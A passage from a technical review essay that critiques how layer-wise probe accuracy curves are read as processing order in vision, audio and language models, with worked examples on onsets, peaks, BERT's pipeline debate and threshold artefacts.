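| Depth, linear (average error) | 0.1127 | 0.1076 | 0.0887 | 0.0875 | 0.0878 | 0.0875 | 0.0992 |
| Share of gain | 0% | 20% | 95% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 54% |
| Depth, MLP (average error) | 0.1110 | – | 0.1007 | 0.0934 | 0.0920 | 0.0947 | 0.1261 |

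Sanghavi places the boundary peak at layers 5 to 6 and the depth peak at layer 8. Sanghavi calls this offset of two to three layers the central finding, concludes that structural features "emerge first", and compares this order to the primate visual cortex, where early areas respond to edges and later ones to shape and depth.

The offset depends on how one breaks the tie between layers 5 and 8, whose depth errors differ by less than a millimetre. If the earlier layer counts as the peak, both properties peak at layer 5 and the offset is zero. Sanghavi also reports the root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large mistakes and is two millimetres lower at layer 8. The paper gives no margin of error for any of these scores.

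Comparing the trained network with the untrained one at each layer does not convincingly break the tie. The trained network's error is lower by 0.0247 at layer 8 and by 0.0236 at layer 5, a difference of 0.0011 in favor of layer 8. The untrained network's own error changes by more than that, 0.0028, between layers 6 and 8.

MLP probe accuracy peaks at layers 6 to 7 for boundaries and at layer 6 for depth, so depth peaks no later than boundaries. These figures don't support Sanghavi's claim that the offset is consistent across both kinds of probe.

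Accumulation depth gives a better argument for the same order. By layer 3, boundaries have made 96% of their gain and depth only 20%. Depth then makes three quarters of its gain in the next block, reaching 95% by layer 4. So boundaries come first, but the gap may be only one layer. It could be larger, because the published tables leave out layers 1 and 2, and boundaries may have passed 90% there. The size of the gap also depends heavily on the depth score at layer 3, which a badly fitted probe could have distorted. Sanghavi has published the code, so other researchers can fill in the missing layers and repeat the fit.

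Onsets don't help to order depth and boundaries. At layer 0, before any attention, the boundary probe already has an average precision of 0.456, well above chance. Boundaries therefore have their onset at the first available layer, so depth can at best tie with them. It may well tie, since every token at layer 0 includes its position and, as Sanghavi points out, the bottom of an indoor photograph tends to show closer things than the top.

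### Does the intervention evidence favour layer 8?

Sanghavi adds two interventions on depth. The first, direction removal, deletes from every token the component along the depth probe's weight vector. This raised the probe's error by 49% to 165%, depending on the layer, while removing a random direction usually made little difference. Sanghavi concludes that depth is concentrated in a single direction out of 768.

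The error may have risen simply because removing a probe's direction disables the probe. A linear probe computes $w \cdot h + b$ from a token $h$. Removing the component of $h$ along $w$ makes $w \cdot h$ zero, so the probe outputs the constant $b$ for every patch unless it is refitted. Its error then depends on how far $b$ is from the real distances, and it would rise just as much if a hundred other directions also contained depth. The probes were apparently not refitted, because the error at layer 0 rose to 0.285 and a refitted probe could have done better by guessing the average distance. Sanghavi concedes that the test shows only that the probe relies on the direction, not that the model uses it.

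The second intervention, activation patching, is more informative about layers. Sanghavi took 20 pairs of images with very different depths, replaced the depth component of one image's tokens with the other's at one layer, and measured how far the probes' predictions at later layers shifted towards the other image's depth. A full shift counts as 1.

| Layer changed | One layer later | Two layers later | Four layers later |
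|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.121 | 0.050 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 0.535 | 0.323 | 0.166 |
| 8 | 0.764 | 0.399 | 0.181 |

A change at layer 1 fades almost at once, which fits the idea that early traces are by-products that later layers don't build on. This supports looking beyond the onset. Sanghavi also concludes that the peak layer has the longest causal reach, but the evidence for that is thin. A change at layer 8 has a clearly larger effect than one at layer 5 when measured one layer later, but the two effects are nearly equal four layers later. Each layer also has its own probe, so if the next probe reads a different direction, the measured effect will shrink even if the change survives intact in the residual stream.

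A peak also depends on where the curve starts to fall. Sanghavi attributes the fall at layer 12 to the final block, which specialises in telling object classes apart and discards geometry. *Layer by layer, module by module* found instead that, in image classification, scores in the deeper layers fell mainly because the probe's images differed from the model's training images. If scores for boundaries and distances behave the same way, the layer at which they peak depends partly on the images used. Sanghavi's two curves come from different image collections, so even a clear offset between them could have reflected the images instead of the properties.

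### A peak that is one video high

Later work can treat a weak peak as better established than it is. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) cites Joseph and colleagues for a Physics Emergence Zone in VideoMAE and uses the zone to choose where to intervene. But Joseph and colleagues got their clearest results for V-JEPA 2, and among the VideoMAE-v2 models only the largest had a reliable zone. Alam worked with VideoMAE-base, a small 12-layer model from the earlier generation, and probed it on the same kind of possible and impossible clips.

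Accuracy was highest at layer 5, at 70.1%. At layer 0 (the output of the first block), it was 69.8%, with a spread of 3.5 points across the five rounds of testing. These percentages correspond to whole numbers of videos out of 288, the combined size of Alam's training and validation sets, which would mean the layer 5 probe got 202 videos right and the layer 0 probe got 201.

Alam describes the curve as consistent with a zone one third of the way into the network. But the important feature of the original zone was the climb from chance to high accuracy, and this curve starts at its plateau. The chance level may also be higher than the 50% that Alam draws, because Alam reversed the answers of any probe that scored below 50% on validation data and reported the new score. With 72 validation videos, a probe that guesses at random would then average about 55%.

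The definition of the zone also changed. Alam defines it as all layers within five percentage points of the peak, which puts the cut-off at 65.1%. Layers 2, 3 and 11 meet the cut-off at 69.1%, 67.4% and 66.0%, but Alam's table marks only layers 0, 1 and 5 as part of the zone. Under Alam's definition, the "middle" zone includes both the first layer of the network (layer 0) and the last (layer 11).

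Alam also uses an experiment to argue that layer 5 is special, but the cut-off it found follows from where the probe was placed. Adding the layer-5 probe's weight vector to the activations at any of layers 0 to 5 changed the probe's prediction on 25% of the videos, while adding it at layers 6 to 11 changed none. The probe takes its input from layer 5, so changes at later layers cannot affect its prediction. The same experiment with a probe at layer 3 would have put the cut-off after layer 3.

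### Reporting a range instead of a layer

Researchers who prefer peaks can avoid such errors by reporting which other layers are nearly as good. In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026) probed Gemma-4-12B, a language model that takes in raw sound, at 49 places. They split the recordings into five parts and tested each probe on each part after training it on the other four. They report two other figures alongside every peak.

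The first is the earliest layer whose score is within one standard error of the peak:

$$\ell_{\text{1SE}} = \min\{\ell : M_\ell \ \ge\ M_{\text{peak}} - s/\sqrt{5}\},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the peak layer's five scores. The second is the unbroken run of layers around the peak that score at least 95% of the peak value. For voicing (whether the vocal cords are vibrating), the peak is 0.8653 at layer 7 with a standard deviation of 0.0037. The standard error is therefore about 0.0017, and the first layer above 0.8636 is layer 5. The 95% run extends much further, from layer 2 to layer 13.

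| Property | Best score | Peak layer | Earliest within one standard error | Layers at 95% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.93 ($R^2$) | 4 | 4 | 3–4 |
| Loudness | 0.94 ($R^2$) | 5 | 5 | 2–7 |
| Speaker identity | 99.7% (accuracy) | 6 | 6 | 3–8 |
| Voicing | 0.87 (F1) | 7 | 5 | 2–13 |
| Speaker's gender | 1.00 (F1) | 8 | 8 | 1–33 |
| Dialect region | 0.25 (F1) | 10 | 9 | 8–10 |
| Speech sound | 0.65 (F1) | 11 | 10 | 8–11 |
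| Word onset | 0.76 (F1) | 11 | 11 | 8–12 |

(F1 is a score between 0 and 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. The row for speech sounds covers only the stretches of audio that a single sound dominates.)

The ranges support much less than the neat sequence from pitch to words that the peak layers suggest. Pitch and loudness peak before speech sounds, since their ranges end before layer 8. But gender is nearly as readable at layer 1 or layer 33 as at layer 8, so its place in the sequence means almost nothing. Rahul and colleagues therefore claim a coarse ordering of stages and no distinct transitions between neighbouring layers.

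These summaries would have prevented most of the problems in the earlier cases. If Alam's reported spread is a standard deviation over the five rounds, the standard error at layer 5 is 0.6 points, and the earliest layer within one standard error of layer 5 is layer 0. For Sanghavi's linear probes, boundaries score at least 95% of their peak from layer 3 or earlier to layer 8 or later, and depth is within 5% of its lowest error from layer 4 to layer 8 or later. The two ranges start at different layers but otherwise overlap almost completely, which is a fairer description than two peaks three layers apart.

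Both summaries have flaws. The 95% rule measures from zero instead of from chance. On a yes-or-no question with a chance level of 50% and a peak of 52%, the cut-off would be 49.4%, so layers at chance would count as near the peak. The one-standard-error rule uses only the variation in the peak layer's score between the five tests. Because every layer was tested on the same five splits, a split with difficult speakers lowers the scores of all layers together, and comparing two layers split by split would detect smaller differences. Rahul and colleagues present both figures as descriptive summaries, not confidence intervals. Both rules also compare every other layer with a maximum that is itself noisy.

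### Counting neurons and features by layer

Instead of probing for chosen properties, researchers can label the units in each layer and count the labels, and the results also seem to support an order from simple to complex. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Colors to Classes* for four vision transformers with the same architecture but different training methods. For each neuron, an automatic method collected the images that activated it most and picked the best-fitting word from a list of 20,000. Dorszewski and colleagues kept the labels with above-average fit, which covered about 320 of the 768 neurons per layer, and sorted them into categories such as colours, textures and objects.

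Colours were the largest category in the first layer of all four models and had nearly disappeared by the last. In the first layer of the model trained to classify images, 19 neurons had the label "green". Textures were common in the early and middle layers, and objects, plants and animals dominated the later ones. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, showed the same general trend. The trend is more surprising in the transformers, whose architecture does not impose it.

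*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) replaces neurons with features from sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Each feature tends to respond to one kind of thing. The researchers annotated 200 features per layer in three vision transformers, about 6,600 in total. Features in early layers mostly responded to colours, lines and other local patterns. One detected L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fell neatly within a patch. A feature at layer 5 responded to the foreheads of many different animals, and features for whole objects became common in later layers.

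These counts show where a kind of feature is most common, so they measure its peak rather than its onset. Dorszewski and colleagues found some neurons for objects in the first layers, so any rule based on first appearance would place objects almost at the start. A probe could read a property from one good neuron as easily as from nineteen. The shares also add up to 100% in every layer, so if neurons for animals become more numerous, the share for colours falls even if the model loses no information about colour.

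The counts in *From Colors to Classes* also leave out what the residual stream already contains. Dorszewski and colleagues labelled the output neurons of each block's MLP, so they counted only what that block adds to the stream. A colour that the first block writes can still be there at the twelfth, even if no neuron in the twelfth block writes it again. The sparse-autoencoder features come from the stream itself and avoid this problem, but that study still only counts them. Both studies are good evidence about how a model divides its units among kinds of features at each depth, but neither can confirm that colour becomes readable before objects do.

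### An earlier peak is not a higher ceiling

Saying that a property peaks earlier is different from saying that it reaches a higher ceiling, although either claim can be mistaken for "the model represents this property better, so it comes first". Only the first is about order. In Rahul and colleagues' results, loudness has a slightly higher ceiling than pitch but peaks one layer later. Dialect region has by far the lowest F1 score in the table but peaks before speech sounds.

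A property can have a low ceiling even when the model represents it well. Sanghavi notes that the people who traced the outlines in BSDS500 often disagreed, and inconsistent labels limit how accurate any probe can be.

A fixed threshold can still make the order depend on the ceiling. Suppose probe accuracy for two yes-or-no properties starts at 50% and rises to a ceiling of 74% for one and 97% for the other, and both have made the same share of their total gain at every layer. To reach a threshold of 70%, the first needs 20 of its 24 points, or 83% of its gain, while the second needs 20 of its 47 points, or 43%. The second will usually reach the threshold first, even though the two tie on accumulation depth and peak layer.

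## The case that layer order is not processing order

Onsets and peaks are competing ways to decide at which layer a model gets to a property. Some researchers think it is a mistake to ask this at all. In their view, an accuracy curve shows where a probe can read a property, but neither its onset nor its peak shows that the model computes one property before another, let alone that it uses one to compute the other. Their three arguments are that a model can compute two properties in parallel, that an average over many images can hide different orders in different images, and that two models can reach the same result in different ways.

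### Two properties at once

Layers run in sequence, so whatever layer 3 adds to the residual stream exists before layer 8 runs. But the model doesn't have to finish representing one property before it starts on another. In the invented twelve-layer model, probe accuracy for both properties improves between layers 3 and 8, where B makes its whole gain and A rises by 10 of its 24 points.

A model can also be computing a property while its probe accuracy curve is flat. Suppose B is true when exactly one of two intermediate results is true. The model could spend its first four layers computing those results, and a linear probe for B could score at chance in all four because neither result predicts B by itself. The onset would then mark only the last step in computing B.

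The accuracy curves could be identical whether later layers use A to compute B or the model computes the two separately. Every reading rule takes only these curves as input, so none can distinguish the two cases.

### How BERT got a pipeline

The best-documented dispute about whether layer order is processing order comes from language models. Older language software ran a series of programs, which labelled each word as a noun, a verb and so on (part-of-speech tagging), analysed the sentence's grammar (parsing), found names, identified who did what to whom (semantic roles), and matched expressions that refer to the same thing (coreference). Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, reported that the layers of BERT, a language model from Google, handle these tasks in the same order, although nobody had built that order into the model.

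Tenney and colleagues measured depth in two ways, and neither is an onset or a peak. For the centre of gravity, they trained one probe per task on a weighted mix of all the layers:

$$h = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s^{(\ell)} h^{(\ell)}, \qquad E_s[\ell] = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \, s^{(\ell)}.$$

Here $h^{(\ell)}$ is a word's activations at layer $\ell$, and $\gamma$ scales the whole mix. The probe learns the weights $s^{(\ell)}$, which are positive and add up to one. The centre of gravity is the average layer number under those weights. A probe that puts all its weight on layer 12 of the larger BERT model has a centre of gravity of 12, but so does a probe that spreads its weight evenly over layers 0 to 24.

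The expected layer weights each layer by the accuracy it adds. Tenney and colleagues trained a series of probes in which each could use layer 0 up to some layer $\ell$, so every probe had one more layer to draw on than the probe before it. With $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ for the gain in score from adding layer $\ell$,

$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{Score}^{(\ell)} - \mathrm{Score}^{(\ell-1)}, \qquad E_\Delta[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \, \Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}.$$

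The accuracy table for A and B doesn't contain learned weights, so it gives no centre of gravity, but it is enough for an expected layer. Its scores come from probes that read one layer each. A probe that can use all the layers so far should do at least as well as the best of them, so take the best score so far as the cumulative score, with layer 1 as the starting point. The gains, in percentage points, are then:

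| Layer added | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 22 | 16 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected layer is the sum of each gain times its layer number, divided by the total gain. This is 115/24 = 4.8 for A and 258/47 = 5.5 for B. A therefore comes first by expected layer, as it does by onset, while B comes first by accumulation depth and peak layer. A's expected layer is lower because a third of its gain comes at layer 2, which outweighs the slow improvement that continues to layer 11.

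The formula gives misleading results when scores fall. Suppose the cumulative score for B dropped to 96% at layer 11 and 85% at layer 12. The formula counts these drops as negative gains and weights them by their large layer numbers, so the expected layer falls to 115/35, or 3.3. This places B before A, at a depth where B's probe still scores 50%. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, found such drops to be common and substantial in the published BERT results.

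### The objection to the pipeline

Niu and colleagues first checked whether the two measures agree with the pipeline order. Across the eight tasks, the expected layer correlates very strongly with a task's place in the pipeline (r = 0.933), but the centre of gravity correlates only weakly (r = 0.319, p = 0.44). Only the expected layer therefore supports the claim that the orders match.

Niu and colleagues object that the expected layer mixes up how late a task's gains come with how spread out they are. In the 2019 results, the largest gain for every task came within the first four layers, and for six of the eight it came at the first. For example, two hypothetical tasks in a 24-layer model might both make their largest gain at layer 1. If one makes 80% of its gain there and spreads the rest evenly over layers 2 to 24, its expected layer is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 13 = 3.4. If the other makes 40%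 of its gain at layer 1 and spreads the rest the same way, its expected layer is 8.2. Their expected layers differ by almost five, although both tasks start at layer 1. Niu and colleagues also found that a measure of how unevenly a task's gains are spread tracks the pipeline order almost as well as the expected layer does (r = −0.869). They conclude that the data fit equally well with a BERT in which surface, grammatical and semantic information run in parallel through all the layers, with the semantic information more evenly dispersed.

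Critics also object to averaging layer numbers, because the numbers only rank the layers. Layer 8 comes after layer 4, but it is not twice as deep in any sense that matters to the task.

Niu and colleagues also examined a simpler version of the pipeline, which has surface information at the bottom of BERT, grammar in the middle and meaning at the top. Jawahar and colleagues (2019) had based it on ten tasks, with a probe at each layer. The rank correlation between a task's supposed level and the layer where its probe accuracy peaked was 0.596, but it fell to 0.269 without the two surface tasks, which were to report a sentence's length and to identify which of a set of words it contains. Grammatical and semantic tasks mostly peaked in the same layers, 6 to 9. The peaks were also shallow. When the task was to identify a sentence's tense, accuracy varied by at most 0.3 percentage points across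 layers 6 to 11.

The second correlation is less damaging than it looks, because it depends on which tasks count as semantic. Three of the five semantic tasks were identifying the tense, whether the subject is singular or plural, and whether the object is singular or plural. A reviewer objected that these are hardly semantic, and Niu and colleagues agree in a footnote that they are arguably grammatical. Moving them to the grammatical group raises the correlation from 0.269 to about 0.60 using the same peak layers, and neither of the two remaining semantic tasks then peaks before any grammatical one. The regrouped results are therefore not evidence against an order, though two tasks are very little evidence for one.

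In their new experiment, Niu and colleagues use a probe called GridLoc. For each sentence, GridLoc learns how much weight to give each word position and each layer, whereas the centre of gravity uses the same layer weights for every sentence. The researchers trained the probe on the same ten tasks with 20 random seeds and recorded the weights over 30 rounds of training, while BERT stayed fixed.

The layer weights were unstable in all three respects:

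- **Sentences:** The layer with the most weight varied from sentence to sentence, with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 2.4 layers depending on the task. (The text puts it at one layer or more in all but two tasks, but the paper's table has four tasks below one.)
- **Seeds:** When the task was to notice that two neighbouring words had swapped places, this standard deviation was 2.16 layers with one seed and 0.78 with another.
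- **Training rounds:** In one run, the average weights did not settle until about round 15.

Across all 600 combinations of seed and round, the correlation with the supposed levels was 0.503 with all ten tasks and 0.134 without the surface tasks.

The word positions the probe attended to were much steadier. It attended to the verb to identify the tense and to the subject to identify the subject's number, and the word was usually the same at every layer. The exception was estimating how deeply nested a sentence's grammar is, for which the probe attended to prepositions at layer 3.2 on average and to nouns at layer 7.3. Prepositions and nouns are word classes, which belong to a single stage of the pipeline, yet the probe used them at different depths.

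Some of this instability probably comes from the probe. Neighbouring layers are so similar that a probe performs almost as well when its weight shifts from one to the next, so different seeds can favour different layers even if BERT does the same thing. GridLoc also used other tasks and a smaller BERT than the 24-layer model behind the expected-layer results, so it doesn't directly test the order from part-of-speech tagging to coreference.

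The evidence supports only a coarse version of the original claim. Surface properties are concentrated in lower layers than the other properties, in both the old scores and the new experiment. Performance on tasks late in the pipeline also keeps improving over more layers than performance on earlier tasks. The evidence does not establish that BERT works in separate stages, where it finishes processing grammar before it starts processing meaning.

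### One average, different images

Average probe accuracy can hide the order in which properties become readable in individual images. Suppose two yes-or-no properties, P and Q, each have a chance level of 50%. P becomes perfectly readable at layer 3 for 70% of images and at layer 9 for the rest, while Q becomes perfectly readable at layer 6 for every image. Until a property becomes readable, the probe performs at chance. Average accuracy for P therefore rises to 85% at layer 3 and 100% at layer 9, while accuracy for Q jumps from 50% to 100% at layer 6. P has the earlier onset but Q has the earlier peak, because P becomes readable first in 70% of images and Q in the other 30%. Measuring each image separately can reveal this split, which more careful measurement of the averages cannot.

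On average, probes on BERT identify the type of a name at earlier layers than its semantic role, but Tenney and colleagues gave an example where this order was reversed. In a sentence that begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probe identified Toronto's role, as the one that got smoked, by layers 2 to 3. Its label for Toronto changed from a place to an organisation, the sports team, only over layers 3 to 7. In another sentence, about the news outlet China Today, the part-of-speech label changed from common to proper noun over layers 3 to 5, while the entity label was changing from a date to an organisation. Tenney and colleagues concluded that BERT can use high-level information to revise low-level decisions, which a fixed pipeline cannot do.

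For images, *When Do Models Actually Decide?* (2026) measured a depth for each photograph in three ResNets, convolutional networks with 18, 50 and 101 layers. A linear probe at each of twelve points, numbered 0 to 11, chose one of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. With $\hat{y}^{(\ell)}$ for the category chosen at point $\ell$, an image's decision layer is

$$\ell^*(k) = \min\{\ell : \hat{y}^{(\ell)} = \hat{y}^{(\ell+1)} = \dots = \hat{y}^{(\ell+k)}\}.$$

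It is the first point whose choice stays the same for the next $k$ points, although the choice may change later. If no point qualifies, the image is assigned the last point, 11. The final column of the table is calculated from the other columns by removing those images.

| Model | Mean, k = 1 | Mean, k = 4 | Never stable, k = 4 | Mean, k = 4, stable images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4.12 | 10.00 | 86.7% | 3.5 |
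| ResNet-50 | 2.86 | 9.10 | 79.0% | 2.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 2.64 | 9.02 | 77.2% | 2.3 |

Requiring four layers of agreement instead of one raised the mean decision layer from 2.6–4.1 to 9.0–10.0. This increase came entirely from the convention for assigning a decision layer to unstable images. The few images that met the stricter requirement met it early, but most never met it because the probes' choices changed at more than half of the eleven steps between points.

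The images also split into an early and a late group. With $k = 2$, 38.6% of images in ResNet-50 had a decision layer among the first four points and 42.2% among the last four, with few in between. The abstract gives 39–43% for the early group in the two deeper networks, but the supplement's tables add up to 38.6% and 33.3%. The late group again includes images that never became stable, which account for 17.6 of the 42.2 percentage points in ResNet-50 and 43.9 of the 53.9 in ResNet-18.

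In ResNet-50, between 88% and 98% of the choices that became stable at the first six points were wrong, so the early group does not consist of easy images that the network recognises quickly. An early stable choice is usually a mistake shared by several weak probes. Taking each image's answer from its decision layer would cut accuracy from 76% to 35%. The study does show that a single depth describes images poorly, but it tracks only the object's category, so it cannot show whether the order of two properties changes from one image to the next.

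### The same destination by different routes

In Mahaut and Baroni's toy example, shape-then-colour and colour-then-shape lead to the same final representation. The order in one model may therefore be no evidence of what the task requires or of what another model with the same accuracy does.

To see how far real models differ along the way, Mahaut and Baroni compared the layers of four large ones. ViT, a vision transformer, and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, learned to classify images. DINOv2 learned without labels, and iGPT learned to predict the next pixel. The comparison uses neighbours. For each image, they find the most similar image according to layer A and look up its rank in the list of most similar images according to layer B. With $r_i$ for that rank when the search starts from image $i$, and $N$ images in all, their measure is

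$$D_{AB} = \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i.$$

This is twice the average rank, divided by the number of images. It is near 0 if the same images are similar in both layers and near 1 if similarity in one layer is unrelated to similarity in the other. With 10,000 images, layers at similar relative depths usually matched best. The exception was iGPT, whose layers all resemble one another and are closest to the early layers of the other models.

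They then asked what makes images neighbours at an early, a middle and a late layer. They sorted images into nine groups by edge density, colour warmth and texture roughness. In the early layers of all four models, more than 48% of an image's ten nearest neighbours shared a group with it, compared with about 15% for a random arrangement. The share fell in the later layers of ViT and ConvNeXt but stayed high in DINOv2 and iGPT. To test whether neighbouring images were also similar in meaning, they compared the names people had given them. Agreement on names increased with depth in every model except iGPT, where it was low throughout and highest in the middle.

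The models share a broad order, from low-level features to meaning, but differ in what happens to the low-level features in later layers. Classifiers discard them, while DINOv2 keeps them to the end. In iGPT, low-level similarity and agreement on names are both highest at the middle layer, so ordering the two by the layer where each peaks would give a tie.

Even "meaning" may not be represented at a single depth within a model. In ConvNeXt, probes for different object categories reached their best accuracy at different layers, which a curve averaged over categories would not show.

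None of this shows that two real models take the shape and colour routes of the toy example. The main comparison pools edges, colour and texture and covers only three layers per model, so it can separate low-level features from meaning but cannot show which of two low-level features comes first.

### A stable order would still need explaining

These arguments show that layer order need not be processing order, but they don't explain why many models have similar layer orders. If edges preceded distance in every architecture, with every random seed and on nearly every image, the fact that a model could have done it differently would not explain that regularity.

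There is some evidence of such regularities in language models. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) repeated the centre-of-gravity method on a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one. The probe has no information about which layers are neighbours, yet its learned weights mostly formed smooth curves when plotted by layer, which random placement would not produce. The order of tasks was roughly the same as in English, though closer analysis showed that information for a single task, part-of-speech tagging, was spread over different parts of the network. Bouwens, in *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, probed four newer models for the type of task in a prompt. In all four, some types, such as spatial navigation and logical reasoning, became decodable earlier than others. However, there were only 215 prompts for 16 types, about 13 each, and a probe might recognise a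 type by its wording.

One property could consistently appear in later layers than another for several reasons. The later property may depend on the earlier one, the explanation most researchers hope for. Or the later property may just be harder and need more steps. Niu and colleagues found that the difficulty of the eight BERT tasks was closely related to how widely their gains were spread over the layers (r = −0.879), which fits the second explanation. Deciding between the two requires changing the earlier property inside the model and seeing whether the later one changes too.

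The order may also come from the architecture. *Looking Beyond the Top-1* found that after a transformer's most likely answer becomes fixed, its second most likely answer becomes fixed, then its third, and so on. The same sequence appeared in text, image and speech models, and even in untrained transformers, so a stable order can exist without any learning.

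## Whether two properties' accuracies can be compared

The claim that a model represents edges before depth relies on comparing two accuracy curves from different tasks. One probe might sort 200 photographs into two categories while the other sorts 10,000 into twenty. Differences like these can shift a curve's onset, peak or ceiling even if the model stays the same.

### How the task moves the curve

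The simplest case is the number of test images. On a balanced yes-or-no question, the score of a probe that guesses has a standard deviation of $50/\sqrt{n}$ percentage points, where $n$ is the number of test images. At a one-sided 5% level, a score therefore counts as above chance only if it exceeds

$$\tau = 50 + 1.645 \times \frac{50}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The threshold is 55.8% with 200 test images, 51.8% with 2,000 and 50.6% with 20,000. In the invented twelve-layer model, accuracy for property B is 54% at layer 4 and 76% at layer 5, so B's onset is layer 5 with 200 test images and layer 4 with 2,000. The onset also depends on which images happen to be in the test set. If the true accuracy at layer 4 is 54%, the measured accuracy will exceed the threshold about 30% of the time with 200 images and about 97% of the time with 2,000.

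Two hundred photographs contain 39,200 patches, but patches from one photograph share lighting, objects and camera angle, so they provide far less information than 39,200 independent test cases would. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues treat the protein, not the amino acid, as the unit, and resample whole families of related proteins together. This made their intervals roughly twice as wide as resampling single proteins did, an increase equivalent to losing three quarters of the data.

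An appendix in Reblitz-Richardson orders six kinds of moral content by the training step at which the best layer's probe first scores 100%. Authority reaches 100% at step 1,000 and liberty at step 3,000. But every score in the table is a multiple of one sixteenth, which fits a test set of 16 sentences for each kind. At step 1,000 the probes got 16 sentences right for authority and 15 for liberty, so the order rests on one sentence. The same probes scored between 62.5% and 75% before the model had any training.

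Wrong test labels lower the whole accuracy curve. If a random fraction $\eta$ of the test labels for a balanced yes-or-no question is wrong, a probe with true accuracy $a$ has a measured accuracy of $0.5 + (1-2\eta)(a-0.5)$. With 15% wrong labels, the measured gain over chance is 70% of the true gain at every layer. The table applies this formula to A and B with 200 test images.

| Property and labels | Onset layer | First layer above 70% | Accumulation depth | Ceiling |
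|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, all correct | 2 | 8 | 9 | 74% |
| A, 15% wrong | 3 | never | 9 | 67% |
| B, all correct | 5 | 5 | 7 | 97% |
| B, 15% wrong | 5 | 6 | 7 | 83% |

Random labelling errors shrink every layer's gain in the same proportion, so they change neither the accumulation depth nor the peak layer. Real labelling errors are rarely spread so evenly. People disagree most about faint outlines, and a model may make faint outlines readable at a different layer from sharp ones.

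The number of classes affects the highest accuracy a probe can reach. Suppose a probe estimates an object's hue on the colour wheel and is off by 9 degrees on average. If the task divides the wheel into two halves of 180 degrees, the estimate lands in the wrong half about 9/180 of the time, so accuracy is about 95%. With twelve slices of 30 degrees, it lands in the wrong slice about 9/30 of the time, so accuracy is about 70%. With a threshold of 80%, hue would have an onset in the two-class task but not in the twelve-class task.

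When classes are uneven, accuracy can fail to reveal a property that a layer represents. Suppose the probe's outputs for images with and without the property form two bell curves one standard deviation apart. If half the images have the property, the best cut-off gives 69% accuracy. If only one in ten does, the best cut-off gives 90.1%, while a probe that always outputs "no" gets 90%. Detecting that difference would take well over 100,000 test images. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, largely avoids this problem. With the cut-off halfway between the bell curves, it is 69% in both cases.

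The risk that a probe memorises its training images depends on both the number of images and the width of the layer. In ResNet-50, the number of channels grows from 256 after the early blocks to 2,048 after the last. A probe for a property with 1,000 training images can therefore lose test accuracy in the late layers from overfitting alone, so that its accuracy peaks at too early a layer, while a probe for a property with 50,000 images is hardly affected. In ViT-B/16 the width is constant, but a linear probe on all 197 tokens has more than 151,000 parameters, about 197 times as many as a probe on one token.

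### One threshold, four plateaus

Reblitz-Richardson dates each property by the training step at which probe accuracy, averaged across a language model's layers, reaches 70%. The results show how different accuracy ceilings affect dates set by a fixed threshold, and the same arithmetic applies when properties are ordered by layer. Two of the study's four tasks change one word that reveals the answer, such as "betrayed" for "greeted". In the other two, the answer depends on how words combine. One asks whether an act is moral in context, such as lying to protect a brother or to humiliate him, and the other asks whether a sentence is grammatical.

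| Property | Step at 70% | Plateau | Share of gain at 70% | Accuracy at 43% of gain | Word-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded words | 1,000 | 96.0% | 43% | 70% | 86% |
| Sentiment | 2,000 | 97.6% | 42% | 70% | 80% |
| Morality in context | 5,000 | 76.9% | 74% | 62% | 63% |
| Grammaticality | 6,000 | 77.4% | 73% | 62% | 59% |

(The two middle columns on gain are calculated from the plateaus, with 50% as chance.)

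To reach the threshold, the first two properties need less than half of their eventual gain, while the last two need almost three quarters. Requiring the same share from all four would lower the threshold for the last two to about 62%. Both of those curves rise over several thousand steps, so they pass 62% well before 70%, and their lag behind sentiment must be shorter than the table shows.

The order could still be right. To support it, the full curves would have to show the same order at every share of the gain, for example at a quarter, a half, three quarters and nine tenths. The starting points would also need checking. The probe for morally loaded words already scored 59% on the untrained model, so reaching 70% is only 30% of its gain from that starting point.

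The evidence for the order of the last two is weak for another reason. The date for morality in context comes from the average of four ways of splitting the data, and the separate splits gave steps 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000. Grammaticality has only one split, which gave step 6,000. The paper reports that the contextual curve is always between sentiment and grammaticality, but in two of the four splits it comes after grammaticality.

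The last column of the table is the strongest evidence against the order. A classifier that only counts words, with no language model, ranks the four tasks exactly as the onsets do. The tasks that are easiest from words alone have the earliest onsets and the highest plateaus. Reblitz-Richardson concedes that onset timing therefore cannot separate contextual understanding from the difficulty of the vocabulary, and relies on a different test for the contextual property, in which the probe is trained on three types of sentence and scored on a fourth that shares almost none of the words that indicate the answer. The score passes 70% by step 3,000, 2,000 steps earlier than the onset in the table. (Part of the difference may arise because one result is averaged over layers and the other apparently is not.) For images, the equivalent of the word-only classifier is a probe on raw pixels.

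### Noise as a second measure

Accuracy also stops being informative once it is near its ceiling. For morally loaded words it averaged 94% at step 4,000 and 95% at step 36,000. Reblitz-Richardson's answer is fragility, which measures how much noise a trained probe can take. The researcher adds random noise to the test activations, without refitting the probe, and finds the critical noise

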